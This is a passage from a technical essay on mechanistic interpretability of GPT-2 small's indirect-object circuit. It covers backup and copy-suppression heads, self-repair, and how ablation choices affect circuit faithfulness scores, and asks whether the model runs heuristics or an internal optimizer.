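In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They concluded that this disproved the dropout hypothesis. The result shows that compensation can arise without dropout, but dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2 small. Testing that would require a copy of GPT-2 small trained without dropout.

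McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that the model was robust to damage that never occurs in normal use, since this seems to waste parameters. They conjectured that training might sometimes break a component by accident, creating a "natural dropout" that rewards robustness.

The 2022 paper's footnote on redundancy suggests instead that the heads look like duplicates only because IOI sentences are such a narrow test. Later evidence mostly supports this. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) observed the backup heads moving names on ordinary text in an undamaged model. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that most of the name movers and backups also help continue repeated sequences of random tokens. Sparse autoencoders revealed a similar difference between two induction heads that had looked like duplicates.

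So these heads are "redundant" with one another on IOI sentences, but a head that is nearly superfluous there may play the main role in other tasks. If dropout explained the backups, they would be spare copies of one rule, and we could infer little from their number about how many rules the model has. Heads with different jobs that happen to overlap on this task would be better evidence for the heuristic-patchwork reading, although the patchwork would be made of fairly general parts rather than many rules for finding indirect objects.

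### Heads that lower the right answer

The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names as name movers do, but lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model hedge. The training loss is $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Suppose a model gives one name 99% and the other 1%. Moving to 90% and 10% raises the loss by about 0.10 when the first name is right, but lowers it by 2.3 when the second is. The change reduces the average loss if the first name is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

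On IOI sentences there is little to hedge against, because GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name. Any benefit has to come from other text, and that is where McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked. They studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and proposed that its main role has three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text.
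2. Head 10.7 attends to that earlier appearance.
3. It lowers the word's score.

For the prompt "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers favour repeating "love". Head 10.7 attends to "love" and suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

Much of the evidence comes from 10.7's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 85% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token, and the best match was that same token 96% of the time. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

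That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same filtering preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, which nobody thinks are copy suppressors. A stricter version computed the head's attention only from the predicted tokens and preserved 25% of the effect. This rose to 61% when McDougall and colleagues allowed for related words and fitted a correction for each token. There is good evidence that copy suppression is the head's main role, but how much of the head's behaviour it explains depends heavily on the test.

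On an IOI sentence, the name movers promote "Mary", and head 10.7 responds to this as it does to any other prediction of a repeated word. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the negative heads depend on the name movers by replacing the input they receive from the name movers with values from a three-name sentence. Both negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names.

The guess that negative heads hedge the model's predictions has some support. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But McDougall and colleagues noted that this change in confidence could be a side effect of a head that formed to stop naive copying, and they didn't claim to know why such heads form.

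Head 10.7 is one of the circuit's best examples for the heuristic-patchwork reading. Its rule helps on average, but the head makes predictions worse on almost as many tokens as it makes them better, and it makes them worse on IOI sentences. Nothing in the three steps checks whether suppressing the word will help this time. However, the rule isn't specific to one task. It is a general correction to copying that happens to be unhelpful on IOI, which is why the head looked in 2022 like a part working against the circuit.

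Copy suppression also explains part of the knock-out result. Without the name movers, nothing promotes "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation to these two heads. The backup heads work differently. The name movers' output normally makes them attend less to the name it promotes, so without that output they attend to "Mary" more and copy it. Removing only the part of the output that directly promotes "Mary" made little difference to most backup heads, so they must be responding to something else in the output, but it is still unclear what.

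### Self-repair in other models

Researchers now use "self-repair" for any case where later parts of a model offset a removal by changing their contributions. McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They tested their Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, removing one whole layer at a time and measuring how every later layer's contribution changed. The effect was strongest when they removed middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

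Two things were happening at once. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before. In other cases, late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to show how different these are. Let a part contribute $x$, which normally equals some input $u$, and let a later part add a response $f$:

$$y = x + f$$

If the later part always erases the first, then $f = -x$ and the output is always 0. If the later part is a true backup, $f$ is 0 while $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, so the output is always $u$. Removing $x$ changes nothing in either case, so an experimenter who sees only that the final output didn't change can't tell whether $x$ never affected it or was producing all of it.

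Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair on ordinary text instead of factual prompts, and in single heads instead of whole layers. They measured it as the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and very uneven. For the same head, later components might compensate for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another.

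Researchers identified two mechanisms behind self-repair. The first is LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by this smaller number leaves everything else larger. By a rough estimate, this alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. The second involves small sets of MLP neurons that partly erase what an earlier head wrote. If a head adds 1 and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by only 0.3. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt.

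Rushing and Nanda wrote that they at first assumed the models were repairing themselves intentionally. The rescaling result counts against this, because repair through rescaling is a by-product of arithmetic applied to every prompt. However, rescaling is not the main cause of the backup behavior in the IOI circuit. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of their added importance.

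The more speculative part of Rushing and Nanda's paper is the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream carries a current guess at the next token and each layer acts to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can move a name, and the earliest one to detect that a name is needed would move it, leaving less error for later heads to correct. In support, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began moving names. Against it, they noted that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups.

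This hypothesis fits the heuristic-patchwork reading less well than the other hypotheses do. If it is right, the overlapping heads are repeated steps of one process that improves a guess, which sounds closer to optimization. But that process still doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. A head that adds a name when no earlier head has done so isn't comparing alternatives, and the experiments found no objective inside the model that it could use to score them.

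### Dormant backups or standing counterweights

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant parts that become active when the name movers fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the parts that seem to compensate already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal releases that opposition.

A deletion can't separate these two accounts, because it compares only two states, before and after. Ahmad and colleagues instead vary the signal gradually. They take a pair of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true and a false version of the same statement, and record the activation of an important upstream part on each. If $m$ is the midpoint between the two values and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the original, they set the activation to

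$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so that $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$:

| Intervention on the true statement | Activation | Dose |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Mean ablation, if the reference average is 5 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Set to the midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| Swap in the partner's value | 2 | −1 |
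| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 |

Only the midpoint removes exactly the information that distinguishes the two statements. In this example, mean ablation leaves half of that information, while zero ablation more than reverses it.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measure how much a later part contributes to the right answer. They do this by swapping in that part's value from the partner prompt and seeing how far the margin between right and wrong answers falls. Between doses of +1 and −1, they find that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

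$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The term "own" is the part's contribution when the upstream signal is neutral, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the contribution depends on that signal. They call a part with negative $\gamma$ a counterweight and one with positive $\gamma$ a relay.

For example, one neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B has own and $\gamma$ both at about −0.40 for true statements. In the intact model, at a dose of +1, it contributes −0.80, which works against the right answer. Its contribution is −0.40 at a dose of 0 and about 0 at a dose of −1. An experimenter who removed the signal would record a gain of 0.40 and might conclude that the neuron had started to favor the right answer, when it was still working against it half as strongly as before.

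Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the signal could reach 81 later parts, and 68 of them had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The fitted lines also predicted measurements at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, although a gentle curve predicted them better. The results therefore support a smooth, graded response more strongly than an exactly linear one.

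They also applied the method to the IOI circuit, exchanging the two names to form each pair and varying the dose on name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together. Ten of the heads they examined sit in later layers, where the change can reach them:

| Head | Role | Slope $\gamma$ | Follows the law? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
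| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, the response is curved |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No, too close to zero |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No, too close to zero |

(Ahmad and colleagues list 11.6 as a backup name mover, but it is not among the eight that Wang and colleagues published.)

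All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, as we would expect if it suppresses whatever the name movers promote. The exception, head 11.10, receives much of the signal through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, 11.10's response became nearly linear, with a slope of −0.27.

The case is weaker for the backup heads. Their slopes are small, and the two with flat slopes, 10.1 and 10.6, are among the four that most resemble name movers. This is hard to reconcile with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' contribution triples, but the experiments differ in ways that could matter. Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers and measured only what the backups write directly to the output. Ahmad and colleagues varied two name movers, let 10.0 respond, and measured each head's total effect.

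"Counterweight" can also be misleading here. A negative slope means that a head contributes more to the right answer as the name movers' signal weakens, not that it works against the right answer in the intact model. Head 10.0, for example, has a negative slope but is itself a name mover. A backup head would also have a negative slope if it attended less to "Mary" when other heads had promoted that name more strongly. For these heads, the real disagreement between the two accounts is whether the response is graded or begins only after a failure. The GPT-2 results favour a graded response, but they come from ten heads on one task, and a few of the classifications change when Ahmad and colleagues leave the intact model out of the fit.

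If the graded account holds, name movers, backups and negative heads could all be heads with fixed connections to one another, some strong and some weak, that operate in the same way on every prompt. The circuit would then have fewer separate rules than its seven classes suggest, and it would not need a process that detects damage or one that monitors the answer and restores it.

### The limits of removal

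Removal experiments can differ in strength from one prompt to the next. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of the name movers gives a dose of about 0 on average, as intended, but the dose varies widely between individual prompt pairs. For head 9.6, it falls outside the range from +1 to −1 in 40% of pairs. Unequal doses, rather than the model, could explain some of the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda saw, although they studied different models and text.

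Removing a head can also put the model into an internal state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warned that the model's behaviour in such a state may be weak evidence of how it normally works, and they recommended avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling step fixed.

Even when removals are well chosen, their effects are not additive. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) traces this to interaction effects, meaning that the effect of changing one head depends on the state of the others. This is why the backups look unimportant when researchers corrupt one head at a time. When researchers restore one head at a time, the previous-token and duplicate-token heads look unimportant, because they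 have no effect without the heads that use their output.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also report that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with their outputs on a three-name sentence lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only those of the 26 circuit heads lowered it by about 4.7. With every head replaced, the model has almost no information to tell the two names apart, so 3.68 should be close to the whole normal difference. The larger drop implies that when only the circuit heads are replaced, the other heads push the output towards the wrong name.

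Because of these limits, removing parts of the model gives poor evidence for or against an internal optimizer. After a knock-out, the rescaling step, copy suppression and fixed counterweights can all make the model appear to reach the same result by another route, which resembles goal-directed behaviour but doesn't require a goal. If the model fails after a removal, that shows it needed the part on those prompts, but the part could have been carrying out a fixed rule or one step of a search. To distinguish between these, researchers would need to change what the model has to work out and test whether the same parts still produce the answer.

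## How much of the model's behaviour the circuit explains

The removal experiments show what particular heads contribute, but not whether the 26 heads together account for how GPT-2 small completes these sentences. Wang and colleagues proposed faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria for judging this. Their circuit did well on faithfulness but failed the hardest test of completeness. It met the criterion for minimality, which had a low threshold. Later researchers found that the scores depend heavily on how they are measured, and that the circuit reproduces the model's right answers much better than its mistakes.

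### The three criteria

All three criteria use the same quantity. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ a circuit, and let $f(C(X); X)$ be the logit difference on prompt $X$ when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated. The circuit's performance is the average over IOI prompts:

$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[f(C(X); X)\big]$$

For the full model, $F(M) = 3.56$. A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that this gap is small:

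$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46. The circuit alone therefore has a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the model's.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism a model uses for a task. Wang and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gives the right answer if either works. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ gets a perfect faithfulness score, because $C_1$ can do the whole task alone. Removing $C_1$ from both the proposed circuit and the model exposes the omission, because the proposed circuit is then empty and fails, while the model still succeeds using $C_2$.

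Completeness generalises this test. For every set of heads $K$ inside the circuit, removing $K$ should affect the circuit and the model in the same way, so this gap should always be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Minimality guards against the opposite mistake of including heads that do nothing. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

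$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is needed because of redundancy. In the imaginary model, removing part of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ still works, but has a large effect once $C_2$ is removed.

### How the circuit scored

Every one of the 26 heads passed the minimality test, in the sense that Wang and colleagues found a set $K$ for which removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. The size of the change varied widely:

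| Head tested | Heads already removed | Logit difference before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 4.11 (previous-token) | 2.2 | 2.28 | 1.31 |
| 8.10 (S-inhibition) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| 9.6 (name mover) | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 11.9 (backup) | All other name movers, backups and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Head 9.6 is one of the three main name movers, but removing it when the other two were already gone slightly improved the circuit's performance. It still passes the minimality test because the score measures only the size of the change. Passing therefore shows that a head has some influence within the circuit, but not that it helps. For backup head 11.9, that influence is barely above the 1% threshold.

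Completeness is much harder to test, since the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. When they removed random sets of heads, or whole classes such as all the name movers, the logit differences of the circuit and the model stayed close. They also built sets greedily, adding one head at a time from a few random candidates to widen the gap between the two. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference (the faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence). The intact circuit's logit difference is 3.10, so the largest gap is about the same size as the difference between the circuit working and not working at all.

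One of the sets that caused these failures contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Another contained a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous-token heads. No missing part is obvious from these sets. Wang and colleagues could not interpret them and left the question open.

They also compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three "fuzzy" heads. By my count that leaves 13 heads, half of the original number. The smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit's 0.46. Random and class-wise removals quickly showed that it was less complete, but under greedy removal the two circuits did about equally badly. If faithfulness were the only criterion, there would be no reason to include the backup and negative heads at all. (On the measure in *Same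 behavior, different mechanism* (2026), three heads are enough to pass a threshold of 0.9.)

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why automated searches tend to miss the same kind of connection. They divide the connections into a component into three types. With AND, the component needs all of its inputs; with OR, any one is enough; and with ADDER, each input contributes separately. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR, so a search that rewards faithfulness and small size will discard the rest. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they identified OR connections as those found by restoring values in a corrupted run but not by corrupting values in a working run. Removing one had little effect, while removing two did more damage. They found that OR connections usually link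 backup paths for the same function.

Chen and colleagues also prefer to test completeness by removing the entire circuit from the model and checking whether performance collapses, because sampling too few sets $K$ can make the original score unreliable. The 26 heads seem to do well on this test, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing their outputs lowers the logit difference by more than its normal value. But this test is easier than the greedy test. It shows that no independent second circuit remains, while the greedy test also measures whether the circuit responds to damage as the model does.

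### What replaces the removed parts

Every score above depends on the values that replace the removed heads' outputs. Wang and colleagues learned this from a mistake in an early version of their work, in which they averaged each head's output over ordinary IOI sentences. Those averages still contained the information that a name was repeated, so removing the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to have little effect. With averages over three-name sentences, removing the three duplicate-token heads from the circuit lowers its logit difference to 0.60.

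Correcting that mistake didn't settle what the right test is. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders kept the 2022 circuit fixed and varied the way they tested it:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of heads | Rises to nearly 150% |
| Use values from single three-name prompts instead of averages | Falls |
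| Ablate at every position instead of only at specified ones | Falls |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Rises |
| Use only prompts in which the subject comes first | Higher than when the subject comes second |

The first row matters most. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads and the connections between them, but they tested it by ablating heads. This leaves every connection between the circuit's heads in place, including ones the description omits, such as those directly from the previous-token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues also cut the omitted connections, the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model does. This suggests that the omitted connections, taken together, normally weaken that preference. The aim is to match the whole model, so a score of 150% is not better than 87%.

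The number of prompts in the average has a less obvious effect. Miller and colleagues could reproduce the 87% figure only by averaging over about four prompts. They guess that an average over so few prompts still carries traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers, while a larger average removes that information. The 2022 paper contains a hint of this instability. Its appendix on minimality lists the intact circuit's logit difference as 2.62, which would make the faithfulness score 74%.

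Miller and colleagues argue that we can't say which of these tests gives the circuit's true score until we say what the circuit is supposed to explain. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what fraction of the characters so far are x's. One connection in the model carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be part of the circuit. Swapping in the value from another prompt leaves the information intact, so the circuit doesn't need the connection. Both circuits are correct, but only the first explains how the model keeps track of position. Earlier researchers had judged three automated search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods themselves swapped in values from other prompts, and none of them seemed to recover it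 fully. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same applies to IOI, where averages over three-name sentences preserve whatever makes the model produce a name at all. In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) add random noise to each part of the model and learn how much each part can tolerate, which avoids choosing replacement prompts by hand. They report smaller and more faithful circuits on IOI than earlier methods found, but adding noise is still a choice about which information to destroy.

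Alexandre Variengien, a lead author on the 2022 paper, later tested the circuit more strictly with causal scrubbing. This method uses prompts with different names to replace the values along every path that an explanation treats as irrelevant. In the ordinary faithfulness test, a name mover can still receive an induction head's correct output by a route that isn't in the circuit diagram. Causal scrubbing closes such routes. The circuit kept about 50% of the logit difference when the MLPs could act anywhere along its paths, and 22% with tighter limits on the paths. These figures are noisy, and in the first experiment the standard deviation across 100 samples was larger than the average.

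Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is still among the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but that many other paths also matter and have no short description. I think that is a fairer summary than any single percentage.

### Averages and individual prompts

An anonymous reviewer of the 2022 paper raised a separate objection, which concerns how the 87% combines different prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the circuit's logit differences, averaged the model's, and divided the first by the second. One could instead compute the percentage for each prompt and then average:

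$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_C]}{\mathbb{E}[f_M]} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_C}{f_M}\right]$$

Here $f_C$ and $f_M$ are the circuit's and the model's logit differences on one prompt. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 2 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on the first and 4 on the second. The first formula gives 100%, although the circuit's value is off by 2 on both prompts. The second gives the average of 50% and 200%, which is 125%. Miller and colleagues say the 2022 team's reply to the reviewer was mistaken, because the average of $1/y$ is generally not 1 divided by the average of $y$.

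On the real circuit, the second formula gives substantially higher scores, but it becomes extremely large when the model is nearly undecided. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000%, and Miller and colleagues found prompts that scored even higher. The reviewer also suggested averaging the absolute gap, $|f_M - f_C|$, so that an excess on one prompt can't cancel a shortfall on another. In the example above, this gives an average error of 2 on a task where the model's average is 3. The 2022 circuit does much worse on this measure than on its headline score.

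Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Some of the variation between prompts may be noise, and it is reasonable to average it away when explaining how the model manages to do the task at all, but not when explaining why it fails on a particular sentence.

### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in just under 1% of IOI prompts, so a circuit can score well on average without reproducing any of these errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore scored the two kinds of prompt separately. They ran the model on 100,000 test prompts, of which it got 884 wrong, and asked how often a circuit chose the same name as the model on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the prompts the model got right. Besides the 2022 circuit, they tested circuits from three automated methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning:

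| Circuit | Size | Right answers matched (mean ablation) | Errors matched (mean ablation) | Right answers matched (swapped values) | Errors matched (swapped values) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

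There are only two candidate names, so whenever the model picks the wrong one and the circuit disagrees, the circuit is right. Under mean ablation, the 2022 circuit corrects about 85% of the model's mistakes, which makes it better at the task than the model it is supposed to explain. When the replacement values come from single three-name prompts instead of a mean, the circuit reproduces more of the model's errors, but it also gets wrong nearly 9% of the prompts the model gets right. Some of the extra matches may therefore occur because the circuit is less reliable, not because it explains the errors better.

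The 2022 circuit matches the model's errors much less often than its right answers. Very little of this gap is explained by the model being nearly undecided when it makes errors, so that any small disturbance would change its answer. Zhang and colleagues paired errors with right answers on which the model had been about equally undecided. Under mean ablation, the circuit still matched 94.9% of the right answers in these pairs and only 14.8% of the errors.

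Another possibility is that automated methods fail to capture errors because their examples include so few. The methods in the table were designed to match the model's output whether or not it was right, but errors made up only about 1% of their examples. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the weight in an ACDC search, the circuit matched 37.0% of errors, up from 9.3%, and 91.0% of right answers, down from 98.7%, which still left most of the gap between the two.

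A circuit can match a model's errors as well as its right answers. When a four-layer model completed the documentation of a Python function, one EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers. On multiple-choice science questions, several gaps between the two shrank once Zhang and colleagues accounted for close calls. The IOI circuits were among the clearest failures.

### Adding the missing parts

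Zhang and colleagues then looked for parts missing from the 2022 circuit. That circuit uses each head at only one position, so a missing part could be a new head or one of the circuit's own heads at another position. They searched 3,574 combinations of head and position for a small set that would reproduce the model's errors without losing many of its correct answers, and chose 63 to add to the original 26.

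They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong:

| Circuit | Errors matched | Right answers matched |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original 26 heads | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| With the 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |
| With random additions of similar structure | 17.3–41.3% | – |
| Original, with a constant push towards the subject's name | 20.4% | 98.93% |

The last row is a control. A circuit could match more errors merely by choosing the subject's name more often, but a constant push toward that name, tuned to lose about as many right answers as the additions did, recovered few of the errors. The additions must therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong. The random additions matched a median of 29.3% of the errors, twice as many as the original circuit, which suggests that some of the missing influence is spread thinly over many heads.

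The improvement also appeared when swapped values were used instead of mean ablation. The additions raised the share of errors matched from 40.9% to 60.9% and the share of right answers from 91.4% to 97.7%. But on a further 5,200 prompts, the additions lowered the share of right answers under mean ablation by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5-point limit Zhang and colleagues had set.

Relative to the original circuit, the extension recovered 137 errors. Zhang and colleagues traced two ways in which the added parts produce them.

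The first begins with the object being given, such as the bone in "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is Sara, but the model gives Courtney a higher probability. Information about the object changes how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name, so they do less to stop the name movers attending to it. When Zhang and colleagues copied only this altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. They also replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with that for "snack", which restored the right answer in 107 cases. In 68 of those, the correction disappeared when they held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, so the object's influence in those cases must have passed through the S-inhibition heads. They don't know which property of the object matters.

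The second involves five heads in the first layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10), which alter how the model represents the right name at the IO position. Two of them, 0.1 and 0.10, are already in the 2022 circuit, but only at the second "John". The five heads' output changes the keys that later heads use to find the right name, so the name movers attend to it less and the negative name movers attend to it more. Copying just these keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while copying the keys from other positions reproduced none. The 2022 analysis left out the name movers' keys, which was reasonable for explaining the average prompt but hid one source of the model's mistakes.

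Most of these errors therefore come from inputs to the circuit that are missing from the 2022 account, not from a separate mechanism that overrides the circuit. The heads that Wang and colleagues identified still determine which name the model outputs. This fits the heuristic-patchwork reading, since the kind of object someone hands over can change the model's answer even though it doesn't affect which of two people receives it.

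### What might be in the remainder

Even the larger circuit misses 56 of the 225 errors, and nobody has a short description of the many extra paths that Variengien's test exposed. Any small subset of a densely connected network will leave something out, even if the network is made entirely of heuristics, so this remainder doesn't make an internal optimizer likely. The parts of it that Zhang and colleagues traced were additional influences on attention, with no sign of a process that compares possible answers against a goal.

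But the traced parts are not a random sample of the rest. Zhang and colleagues searched only among attention heads, for additions that reproduced errors, and left the MLPs running throughout. They could not have found a process that is mainly in the MLPs or that pushes towards the right answer, so their results are weak evidence of what a search for such processes would find.

A higher score wouldn't settle the matter either. The 13-head circuit comes within 0.1 of the model's average logit difference while omitting half of the heads already known to matter, so a circuit can match the average closely and still leave out a lot. And if GPT-2 small used a search process only on other kinds of text, even a complete account of IOI would miss it.

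## Changing the prompts: one rule or several

The 15 original templates can't show which rule GPT-2 small follows, because several rules give the same answers on them. For example, "drop the repeated name" and "avoid the subject of the last clause" both work. New prompts can distinguish them. If the model lists the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the other, it should have no way to choose when both names occur twice. It should also handle three people as easily as two, and it shouldn't matter what the people are called. GPT-2 small departs from each of these predictions to some degree, although it seems to use mostly the same heads throughout.

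### Repeating both names

Wang and colleagues tried the first of these tests in 2022. They inserted a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the opening clause and the final one. Both names then occur twice, so the three-step rule leaves no name to output, and a model that followed it would have no basis for choosing between them.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
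|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John (control) | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control matters because an extra sentence makes the prompt longer, separates the final clause from the opening, and adds another name, and any of these changes might confuse a small model. The control prompts contain all of them, yet the model did slightly better on these prompts than on ordinary ones. The harm must therefore come from repeating Mary's name, as we would expect if the model relies on detecting repeated names.

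But 23.4% is well below the 50% that guessing would produce, so the model must have more information about which repeated name to avoid. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but they did not investigate the consequences. They also acknowledged that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

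In a smaller test from 2026, repeating the name barely reduced the model's performance. The repeated name was part of a place name: John and Mary went to "Mary Park" in one version of a sentence and "Cedar Park" in the other. Across 128 matched pairs, the duplicate-token heads clearly detected the second "Mary", giving more than half their attention to the first one. But the logit difference fell by only 0.23 on average, compared with 2.3 in the 2022 test, and the share of right answers fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. The S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John".

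Detecting a repeated name is therefore not enough to suppress it, because later heads also have to use that information. The test involved no patching, so it can't show why those heads made little use of the repetition in "Mary Park". The reason may be grammatical, since "Mary" is the subject of "Mary had a good day" but only part of a label in "Mary Park".

### S2 hacking

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the 26-head circuit itself on prompts like these. Their "DoubleIO" prompts add one statement about Mary, such as "Mary was happy". Their "TripleIO" prompts add a second, such as "Mary sat on a bench", so that her name occurs three times. They generated 200 prompts of each kind and compared the circuit with the full model:

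| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The model gets worse each time Mary's name is repeated, but it still gives her odds of about 8 to 1 over the other name on DoubleIO and 3 to 1 on TripleIO. (Odds of 8 to 1 give Mary 89% of the probability shared between the two names, which is different from the model being right on 89% of prompts.) The circuit's performance hardly drops. On TripleIO, it gives the right name much higher odds than the model does, even though the rule it supposedly carries out has no answer there.

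Nainani and colleagues traced this success to the way researchers test circuits. Researchers run the circuit alone by replacing everything outside it with averages. The circuit includes each head only at the position where it mattered on ordinary prompts, which for the duplicate-token and induction heads is S2, the second "John". In the full model, these heads also mark the second "Mary" as a repeat, but the isolated circuit replaces that output with an average. The S-inhibition heads then receive only the mark on "John", which is always the wrong answer, and steer the name movers away from it.

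They called this "S2 hacking". The name suggests that the circuit exploits a shortcut, but the ablation itself revealed the answer. This can't happen on ordinary prompts, because only John's name is repeated and the ablation has no competing repetition signal to remove.

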